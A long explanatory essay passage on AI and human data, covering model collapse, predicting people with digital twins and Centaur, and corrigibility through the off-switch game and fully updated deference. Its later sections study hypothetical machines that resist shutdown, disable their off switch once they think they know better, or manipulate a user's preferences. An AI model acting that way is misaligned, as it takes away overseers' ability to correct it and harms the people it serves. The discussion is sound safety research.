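Jangjoo and colleagues warn that large neural networks operate very differently from the models they analysed. Another theoretical paper, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), shows that a model can avoid collapse even as the real share of its training data shrinks towards zero, but only if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data and certain standard assumptions hold. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the usual practical advice is still to keep real human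 data in the training set.

### Checking the output

A check can improve an AI system as well as prevent decline. AlphaProof's generated proofs were synthetic data, and the program improved because a proof checker rejected the invalid ones. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much a check could add. They trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. Among 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time. But choosing from the 50 by the network's own probabilities gave an answer that accurate only 19.2% of the time, so those probabilities couldn't identify the good answers.

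The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong with probability $p$. A filter keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the right answers and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. The right answers outnumber the wrong ones afterwards if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, or

$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi} .$$

If the filter keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model can be wrong up to 75% of the time before wrong answers outnumber right ones in the filtered data. If the model is wrong 70% of the time, 56% of the filtered answers are still right. In the idealised setting the researchers analysed, a new model trained on unlimited data of this kind becomes perfectly accurate, much as a large majority vote can be right when individual voters often aren't. If the original model is wrong more than 75% of the time, the new model instead learns the opposite of the truth.

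More capable models are not always better at selecting training data. In a test on news summaries written by Llama 2, the summaries Llama 2 itself selected were better training material than those selected by the newer Llama 3.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output after a filter had removed the poor images. The results looked about as good as those from a generator trained on the collection's full 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images deteriorated severely. In the long run, though, the filter's errors limit how good the images can get.

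The researchers traced the improvement to the filter by analysing a simpler model. The filter contains information about the truth that the generator lacks, and each round passes on a little of it. Eventually the generator's estimate settles at the value the filter is centred on. Making the filter stricter changes how fast the estimate reaches that value, but not the value itself. If the filter is biased, the early gains stop and may reverse.

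### Which safeguards need living people?

The developers of leading models have already collected huge amounts of text from before chatbots were common. Whenever a new model goes wrong, they can return to that text and train a replacement from scratch. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls recovery from collapse "nearly impossible", but that applies to a model that is still being trained on AI-generated text. New companies are in a weaker position, because the web text they collect today mixes human and synthetic writing with no reliable labels.

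An archive of human data goes out of date, but observation and experiment can supply much of what it lacks. Testing a new alloy in a laboratory, for example, doesn't require anyone's opinion.

People also learn mostly from other people, and human knowledge has not collapsed as a result. One reason is that people can test what they read, for example by heating water to check a claim that it boils at 50 degrees. Learning from earlier learners can even create order. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simplified networks that learn from one another's output over many generations, and whose data can settle into a stable structure instead of decaying.

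A system still has to observe people as subjects to keep up with changes in them, such as new slang. Some checks also depend on people. A computer can test a proof or a program, but a joke is good only if people find it funny. A model of the audience's taste could replace the audience, at least for a while. But Yi and colleagues' result implies that a system trained to write comedy against that model would gradually take on the model's mistakes, and its jokes could keep scoring well after real audiences had stopped laughing. Someone would have to check the model against real people's reactions from time to time, and more often if their sense of humour was changing quickly.

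## Can machines predict people so well that watching them adds nothing?

How often developers need to go back to real people depends on how well their models already predict people's choices. People don't always repeat their own choices, so even the best predictor would sometimes be wrong. Once a model reached this limit on accuracy, called the noise ceiling, watching the same people answer the same questions would no longer improve its predictions, at least until the people changed.

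### A thousand interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model could predict individual people's survey answers. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and views on current issues. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as religion, race relations and public policy, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers gave the model each person's interview transcript and told it to answer the survey as that person would.

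The model picked the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.85. The model scored 0.71 when given only a person's age, gender, race and political views.

The ratio makes the model look closer to the participants than it was. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time, which is already a score of about 0.33. Counting from there, the model covered

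$$\frac{68.85-27.03}{81.25-27.03} \approx 0.77$$

of the distance to the participants' own consistency. Most of that took no interview, since the four demographic facts were enough to get about 58% of the answers right. The interviews closed a little under half of the remaining gap.

The participants' consistency may also be too low a ceiling. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a question 90% of the time and a different one 10% of the time. Her answers on two occasions will match only 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time. In general, if people repeat their answers at an average rate $s$, and each answer is an independent draw from fixed habits, the best possible accuracy $A$ satisfies

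$$s \le A \le \sqrt{s} .$$

For $s = 0.8125$, the ceiling is between 81% and 90%. It is at the bottom of that range if people are perfectly consistent on some questions and answer the rest at random, and near the top if they are slightly inconsistent on all of them. The model was therefore somewhere between 12 and 21 percentage points short. (Participants who remembered their first answers would make $s$ too high, and participants who changed their minds would make it too low.)

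More interviewing of the same kind probably wouldn't close the gap. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.79, so a fifth of an interview provided more than half of its benefit. The score also covers only one kind of behaviour. In games where participants could win real money, the interviews did not make the model's predictions significantly more accurate than demographic facts did. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that matching recorded answers is much easier than passing for someone in conversation or continuing to match that person over the years.

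### Digital twins

In this field, a *digital twin* is a language model set up to answer as a specific real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin from one person's answers to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other matters. They then ran 19 new studies, with mostly new questions, and compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

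The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 means a perfect match and random answers score 0.629. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. Even a model with no information about the person scored 0.734.

The other 500 answers did help to tell people apart. Across participants, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic twins. A correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins answer 3 and 3, each is off by one. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one, but the higher answer belongs to the twin of the person who feels less in control.

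A correlation of 0.20 is low, and participants' inconsistency can't explain it. Under the usual statistical assumptions, if people's repeated answers to a question correlate at $\rho$, the highest correlation a predictor can reach with their answers is $\sqrt{\rho}$. For inconsistency alone to limit the twins to 0.20, $\rho$ would have to be 0.04, meaning people answered almost at random, but these participants had been fairly consistent in earlier surveys.

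Peng and colleagues found that the twins answered more like the uninformed model than like the people they represented. Their answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. When a question had a correct answer, the twins tended to give it, even when their human counterparts did not. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1, the model used for the main results.

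Park and colleagues respond to these findings in a later version of their study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. When the model had only demographic facts, its answers again resembled its default answers more than the person's. When it had both an interview and earlier survey answers, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and its default answers 64% of the time. People matched themselves 80% of the time in the same test.

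Digital twins can pick up individual differences, at least when the new questions resemble the old ones. In the interviews, participants directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring their answers to another four in ten. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions were less similar to anything their participants had already answered.

The simulations still predicted people's choices in economic games poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 error from predicting the group's average choice for everyone. People differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21, so there was room for better predictions, but knowing what people had said about themselves didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them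 when money or reputation is at stake.

### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

Another approach is to train a model on what people do instead of what they say about themselves. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on over ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For example, participants chose between slot machines or picked the odd one out of three objects.

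The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models psychologists had designed. It beat those models in all but one experiment. It also did better on an experiment with an unfamiliar story about magic carpets, though the training data included the same task with a story about spaceships.

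One of the experiments gives a rare indication of what a ceiling on prediction might look like. Participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to suggest a rule that explained the choices. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that allowed for this fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did (71.7 against Centaur's 72.5, where lower is better).

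If a short formula predicts as well as Centaur, a model with 70 billion parameters, there may be little left to predict in that experiment. But the researchers used Centaur to find the formula, so both could be missing the same thing.

Critics have mostly objected to what Centaur is supposed to explain. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, told The New York Times (2025) that prediction was "a red herring", because the researchers had not built Centaur on any theory of how the mind works. Marcel Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that this approach leads to a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

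A shop that can predict sales may not need to know why customers buy, but a model that has learned the wrong reasons for people's behavior is likely to fail when circumstances change. There is some evidence that this happens to Centaur. Neuroscience News describes later tests in which it failed to respond to what the questions meant. Peng and colleagues also got worse results when they built their twins on Centaur than when they used GPT-4.1, though they say the cause may have been the format of their questions or the older model that Centaur is built on.

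Larger models may solve part of the problem. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 35 models on the same collection of experiments. In one gambling task the best model predicted 72% of choices, and they estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times as much computing. But in at least a third of the tasks, they don't expect size alone to improve predictions. Some of these tasks involve attitudes to risk, which can vary in the same person from one session to the next, so noise may partly explain this. Others involve people with amnesia or mental illness, whose behaviour models have had less opportunity to learn.

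Models also predict the opinions of some populations much better than others. On the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, more capable models were clearly better at predicting opinions in Canada but hardly any better at predicting them in Pakistan or Myanmar. This pattern closely followed how often the names of each region's cities appeared in a sample of training text. A model could therefore run out of things to learn about Canadian opinion while a few thousand interviews in Myanmar would still teach it a great deal.

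### Predicting the next move in chess

Chess should be one of the easiest places to reach a noise ceiling, because people have recorded so many games. The Maia networks of McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg predicted a person's exact move between 46% and 52% of the time, depending on the players' ratings. Letting Maia search ahead made its predictions worse, even though searching ahead makes a chess program stronger.

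Some of the missing 48% must be noise. If only half the players at a given rating choose the most popular move in a position, no predictor that sees only the position and the rating can be right more than half the time. Researchers can calculate this limit for common opening positions by counting what people played, but most middle-game positions are too rare for that, so nobody knows the limit for a whole game.

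It isn't clear that accuracy has levelled off. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that *Maia-2* added both players' strength as an input, sorting them into 11 rating bands that the network combines with the position. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia. If that is a relative gain on comparable positions, it would mean an accuracy above 60%, and Maia would have been well below the highest achievable accuracy despite all its data. However, one paper's comparison with its chosen baseline is weak evidence.

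The limit on prediction accuracy also depends on what information the model has. A chess player may always answer a certain opening in the same way, or blunder because she has four seconds left on her clock. A model that doesn't know who is playing or how much time is left has to treat both moves partly as chance. To predict them better, it would need records that include this information, rather than more games of the kind it already has.

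### Why lives are harder to predict than answers

The course of someone's life over several years is much harder to predict than a chess move. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict how the lives of at-risk American children would turn out. It used a study of about 5,000 children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000. According to *Psychological Predictors of Sexual Intimate Partner Violence against Black and Hispanic Women*, which used the same study, interviewers returned to the families when the children were one, three, five, nine and 15. Ziems and colleagues still consider this kind of forecasting an unsolved problem.

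Ziems and colleagues ran a similar test on *Americans' Changing Lives*, a survey that has followed a group of adults since 1986. They gave a model a person's answers from the first five rounds, which ended in 2011, and had it predict an answer from 2019. The best model was right 65% of the time. They estimate that raising accuracy by another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing, and that accuracy would never exceed 77% if the current trend continued.

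That 77% is an extrapolation from models trained mainly to predict text, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. The researchers say it need not apply to newer systems that reason at length or look things up. It also isn't a noise ceiling, so a different method might exceed it.

The errors have three possible causes, and how much more a system could learn depends on which is responsible. The first is chance. Two people with the same history may end up in different circumstances because one happened to sit next to a future employer on a train. If nothing recorded beforehand could have predicted the meeting, more data about either person would not improve the prediction.

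An event can look like chance when the data leave out its cause. A survey may show that a man had a steady job in 2011, but not that his employer was already planning to close the factory. Nobody could predict his dismissal from the survey, though the company's directors would expect it. Asking him the same questions more often would help little, but access to the company's plans would make his dismissal predictable.

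The third reason is that there are too few people to learn from. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a family can combine in over a million ways, so most combinations would not occur even once among 5,000 families. A model has to guess which differences matter. More families would help with this, even if the researchers asked them no new questions.

Researchers can separate these causes only in part. If accuracy rises when they add more families, they had too few. If it rises when they add new kinds of questions, they were missing relevant facts. Any remaining error might be chance or something they haven't thought to measure. Researchers can repeat a survey question to see how consistent a person's answers are, but they can't repeat the same eight years of someone's life to see how much the outcome varies by chance.

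### Working with people

Some systems have to cooperate with people as well as predict them, and this can make even a little human data valuable. A program can learn chess without people because a strategy that never loses to a perfect opponent never loses to a weak one either. But a strategy for cooperating with one partner may fail with another. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. Copies of a program that practise together may settle on the left, then collide with people in a building where everyone keeps right. If a task involves five arbitrary two-way choices like this, a program that chooses at random has a 1 in 32 chance of matching people on all of them.

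Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) studied this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen and must put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup without getting in each other's way. Some agents trained by playing with copies of themselves, and others by playing with a simple model of human play that the researchers made from recorded games.

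The self-trained agents did very well with each other. With the human model as a partner, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. The human-trained agents seemed to gain mainly by adapting to what their partner was doing. In a related test, a program that planned its moves in advance benefited only when it had an exact model of its partner, so an approximate model of how people cook was not enough.

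Since then, researchers have tried giving agents a wider range of artificial partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in a kitchen where the cooks have to move around a ring. People who played with an expert human partner scored 3.25 on average. Only CoMeDi, an agent designed to handle many different conventions, did better. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that variety in training can make up for a lack of practice with people.

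The designers still have to know what kinds of variety to include. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with artificial partners who were all skilled at the game in different ways. It then played with a person who wanted to make tomato soup. Onion soup was the better strategy, so none of its practice partners had behaved like this. The agent did not adapt to what the person was doing and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The researchers responded by adding practice partners with preferences that don't maximise the score.

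An agent that had practised with enough different partners might never need another recording of human play, but it would still need to watch the person in the kitchen. If it knows only that 10% of people prefer tomatoes, it can't tell whether this player does, but it might be able to after seeing her pick up two. A good general model of people makes watching her more useful, because the agent can draw the right conclusion from less evidence.

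### Which knowledge of people wears out

Averages are the easiest thing to learn about people. If half of a large population holds an opinion, a random sample of 1,000 will usually measure that share to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of 100,000 to within about 0.3. After that, one more respondent barely improves the estimate. The same is true of stable habits, such as how people divide their attention between a reliable expert and a majority. A model could plausibly learn most of these averages and habits so well that more data would add almost nothing. Current digital twins are far from that point. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer to a question was about as accurate as asking ten people.

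Even perfect knowledge of this kind goes out of date. Suppose a company knows everyone's favourite brand of coffee, and 2% of people switch each month. If everyone is equally likely to switch, then after a year

$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 22\%$$

of them will have changed brands at least once. The company might predict the total number of switches from past years without knowing who had switched. So it could stop surveying people to learn how loyal coffee drinkers are long before it could stop recording what each of them buys.

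AI systems can also make their own knowledge of people obsolete, because people respond to them. Imagine a museum that publishes an AI forecast of how full it will be. Some visitors stay away if they expect a crowd, so when the forecast is $f$, the museum actually fills to

$$a(f) = 0.9 - 0.6f .$$

With no forecast, or a forecast of zero, the museum would be 90% full. If the system learned from those days and published a forecast of 90%, enough people would stay at home to leave the museum only 36% full. A forecast of about 56% would come true, because it accounts for the people who stay at home after seeing it.

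People can therefore sometimes be predicted even when they react to the forecast. But the museum can find the right forecast only by observing how visitors respond to forecasts, and records from before the forecasts existed can't include those responses. It would have to observe visitors again if they came to trust the forecasts more, or if they began asking their own AI assistants when to go.

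## Would a system that knew what people want still need to ask them?

Museum staff who can predict where every visitor will go may still not know whether someone who leaves after ten minutes was bored or only came to see one painting. A system that acts on people's behalf has to know which explanation is right.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. The machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them (set out as three principles in Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*).

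A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would keep it from reaching the objective. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If its designers chose the wrong objective, it has the same reason to stop them from correcting it. A machine that is unsure of its objective can instead treat an attempt to stop it as evidence about what people want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire and the mother blocks the door. A robot with a fixed instruction would try to get past her, but one built to do what she wanted, without being certain what that was, would infer that she wanted the children to stay at home.

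Researchers call this kind of arrangement an *assistance game*. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot take turns acting to achieve the person's objective, which the robot doesn't know at first. The robot learns from what the person does, and the person can choose actions with that in mind. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions AssistanceZero, a system that plays assistance games with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in Minecraft, a video game about building.

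### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines when such a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$, which is negative if the action would harm her. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait for her verdict.

If she knows her own interests and acts on them, she will allow the action when $U$ is positive and switch the machine off when $U$ is negative. Acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, and waiting is worth

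$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] .$$

Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0, waiting can't be worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action might help but might also harm.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.6\times10 - 0.4\times10 = 2$. Waiting has an expected value of $0.6\times10 = 6$, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The difference of 4 is the *value of information*, which is how much learning something before making a decision improves its expected outcome.

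If the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so waiting is still better, but only by 0.1. If asking took up time worth 0.2 to the person, the machine would serve her better by going ahead. If the machine were completely certain, her verdict would have no value as information.

The argument also requires that her verdict depend on $U$. If a machine loses power at random, as in a lightning strike, the failure is not evidence that the machine was doing something harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine gains nothing by leaving itself open to such interruptions.

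### When the person makes mistakes

Real people sometimes approve things that harm them and refuse things that would help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler probably doesn't.

Suppose the person gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. If the action is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, waiting is worth

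$$10\,p(1-e) - 10\,(1-p)e = 10(p - e) ,$$

and acting is worth $10(2p-1)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $e = 0.05$, waiting is worth 9.4 and acting is worth 9.8, so the machine acts without her verdict. In general, waiting is at least as good as acting when

$$p - e \ge 2p - 1, \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - p \ge e .$$

The machine therefore waits only while its own chance of being wrong is at least as high as the person's error rate. At $p = 0.6$, it would wait for a person who was wrong up to 40% of the time.

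This rule assumes that a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good. If a good action gains $G$ and a bad one loses $L$, the machine waits as long as

$$\frac{L}{G} \ge \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{e}{1-e} .$$

With the same 99% confidence and 5% error rate, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so a machine that counted the possible harm as six times the possible gain would wait after all. This is reassuring when the possible harm is a disaster, provided the machine recognises it as one.

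The opposite happens when the machine expects its mistakes to do little harm. In Neth (2025), *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. There is a 10% chance that the booking would be bad for her, yet Rob will book without asking if it expects her answer to be wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. This is because she would lose only 5 on average from a bad booking, but 45 from wrongly turning down a good one.

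People's answers vary by more than 1.2% even on serious matters. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), more than 400 people repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair came up again within two weeks, they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often for difficult pairs. If every departure from a person's usual answer counted as an error, a machine facing equal gains and losses would stop deferring to people once it was 94% confident on the easy pairs and 80% confident on the hard ones. But some of those people may have changed their minds for good reasons.

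People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the probability that the person approves an action be

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}} ,$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. If the wrong verdict would cost her $\beta$, she gives it 27% of the time. If it would cost her five times as much, she gives it 0.7% of the time. Suppose the machine's belief about $U$ is a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is then

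$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C) .$$

Here $\pi'$ is how quickly her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting is attractive when the machine is very uncertain and her verdict closely tracks her interests. The subtracted amount is how much would be lost if her interventions were random.

Designers could make the machine defer more by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but that would also make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating its uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

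Neth adds that learning from a person is different from deferring to her, because a machine can ask her a question and then ignore the answer. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

The off-switch result also assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that some plausible designs meet neither condition. For example, a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it, much as a patient might decline a test because of the risk of a false alarm. *The Oversight Game* cites a further result, that even a machine that shares the person's goals can resist shutdown if it has private information. It may expect her to stop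 it because she hasn't seen the evidence it has.

It can still be rational for the machine to act, and the toddler's car should keep driving. But Russell's approach was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. Neth argues that if the machine's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

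### What happens when the learning is over

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about the person's objective only from her verdict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from them and then make its own decision.

Suppose the machine can work out what she wants from her messages and past purchases, with an error rate of $r$. Acting on its own conclusion is worth $10(p-r)$, by the same calculation that made her verdict worth $10(p-e)$. If we ignore the time and resources the research takes, the machine defers only if $r$ is at least as high as $e$. With $p = 0.6$, a person who errs 5% of the time and a machine that errs 1% of the time, deferring is worth 5.5 and the machine's own research is worth 5.9. The machine is still very unsure whether the action is good, but it no longer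 defers because it has a more accurate way to find out than asking her.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. A machine is fully updated when it has used all the evidence it can get, after which it has no reason to defer. Alexander illustrates the problem with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, arguing that it should let them because they know something it doesn't. The machine asks them for their favourite colour, learns that the answer is red, and goes on to make red paperclips.

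Yudkowsky adds that the machine will stop asking once further evidence is not worth the effort of gathering, even if it is still uncertain. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it can still act then.

Russell replied that the machine in this example must have started with absurd beliefs, giving zero probability to people wanting anything but coloured paperclips. A machine with reasonable starting beliefs would do much better. Even if it ended up slightly wrong about what people want, and delivered only 99.9% of what was possible, people would probably be far better off than through their own efforts. He also argued that gathering more evidence is itself an action, which the machine should ask about unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, because a robot could get in the way just by standing on a railway line to observe people.

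Another point in Russell's favour is that a machine's refusal to be switched off serves a person's preferences if the machine has learned them correctly and refuses only when switching it off would be worse for her. The refusal is dangerous only if the machine is wrong. The concern is therefore that learning might end with the machine confidently mistaken, since the end of learning isn't harmful in itself.

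But people want an off switch for that very case, because they may have made a mistake anywhere in the machine, including in the rule it uses to learn what they want. They would hardly need the switch if they could write a rule that was sure to reach the right answer. Without such a rule, the machine's uncertainty will protect them only while it lasts. This could still be valuable if it lasted a long time, since researchers could use the time to improve the rule. Alexander concludes that the dispute depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

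It is easy to see how this might happen. Suppose an assistant that manages an old man's diary considers only two theories, that he wants company and that he wants exercise. In fact he wants to plan his own days. If his behaviour in a typical week has a probability of 0.3 on the company theory and 0.2 on the exercise theory, each week multiplies the odds in favour of company by 1.5. If the assistant starts with even odds, after 20 weeks they are

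$$1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$$

to 1. The assistant is then more than 99.9% sure of something false, and another 20 weeks of the same behaviour would only make it surer. Giving it a longer list of theories would help if the list included the true one and his behaviour could distinguish it from the others.

### Wants and mistakes

Behaviour alone can't make that distinction, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They suppose that the machine can already predict a person perfectly, so that watching her would teach it nothing more about what she will do. They describe her with a *reward function* $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is then

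$$\pi = p(R) .$$

The machine knows a person's policy $\pi$ and has to work out their reward function $R$. But any reward function, paired with a suitable planner, would produce exactly the same behaviour.

A man who orders dessert every evening may want dessert and be good at getting what he wants. He may want to lose weight but lack the willpower. He may have no preference and order out of habit. He could even hate dessert and always do the opposite of what he wants. A machine would predict the same order in every case, but it should offer him the menu in the first case and perhaps help him resist dessert in the second.

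The data can't rule out the silly idea that he does the opposite of what he wants. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so reversing both the wants and the planning leaves the behaviour unchanged. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits, but the reversed theory is almost exactly as simple as the original. A machine that chose the reversed theory would work towards what the man most wanted to avoid.

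Some false theories are probably simpler than the true one. A few words are enough to say that a person always wants to do exactly what she does, or that she wants nothing. A realistic account has to include the details of her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue, but don't prove, that any account people would find reasonable needs a lot of such detail.

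The theorem still applies if the machine asks the man what he wants, because his answer is also behaviour. He may say he wants to lose weight because he does, or because he is embarrassed about the dessert. To interpret either his order or his answer, the machine needs assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and observation alone can't supply them.

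People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. A language model trained on human writing presumably learns to predict those judgements, and could predict that nearly everyone would reject the idea that a man hates the dessert he keeps ordering. That makes gross errors less likely in practice. But designers would still have to decide whether the model should rely on those judgements, and whose judgements to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

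Human ratings can also mislead a system about what people want. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person told to pick the better of two answers may be unable to rank them, for example when one is kinder and the other more thorough. If she has to choose anyway, she may choose differently next time. A system that assumes she always has a preference will treat the change as an error, and so will have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they can't compare the two.

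### Wants that change

What a person wants can also change, sometimes because of the AI system itself. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Even a system that predicted both requests perfectly might not be able to determine which one to obey.

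In another of their examples, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one has a value of −100 to him. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth +100. If the system judges every step by what Bob wants at the time, ten steps of this add up to

$$-100 + 9\times100 = 800 ,$$

so it will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective.

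Judging everything by Bob's original wishes would avoid this, but only if he starts out sceptical. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep supplying him with conspiracy theories, even though he might otherwise have lost interest in them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which wishes count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

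In the kidney study, some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over the sessions by considering fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think a system should follow a considered change of view and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but a record of choices doesn't clearly distinguish a real change of mind from tiredness or random variation. Even when the change is considered, it isn't obvious whether the system should follow the earlier view, the later one or some combination.

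*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit how much a system may change people instead of deciding which of their wishes is authoritative. It compares how a person's preferences would develop under the system and under some baseline, then caps both the total difference and the size of any single shift. This would rule out a rapid conversion like Bob's. But somebody has to choose the baseline and the caps, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a suitable baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of life. A teenager's preferences, for example, would change a great deal without any AI system.

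### Asking for permission

So far, the reason for asking people has been to learn from their answers. People also ask because the decision belongs to someone else. A surgeon may have known a patient for years and be certain that he will agree to an operation, but she still has to ask him. She learns nothing new when he agrees, but his agreement gives her permission to operate. If he refuses, she can't go ahead on the grounds that her predictions are usually right.

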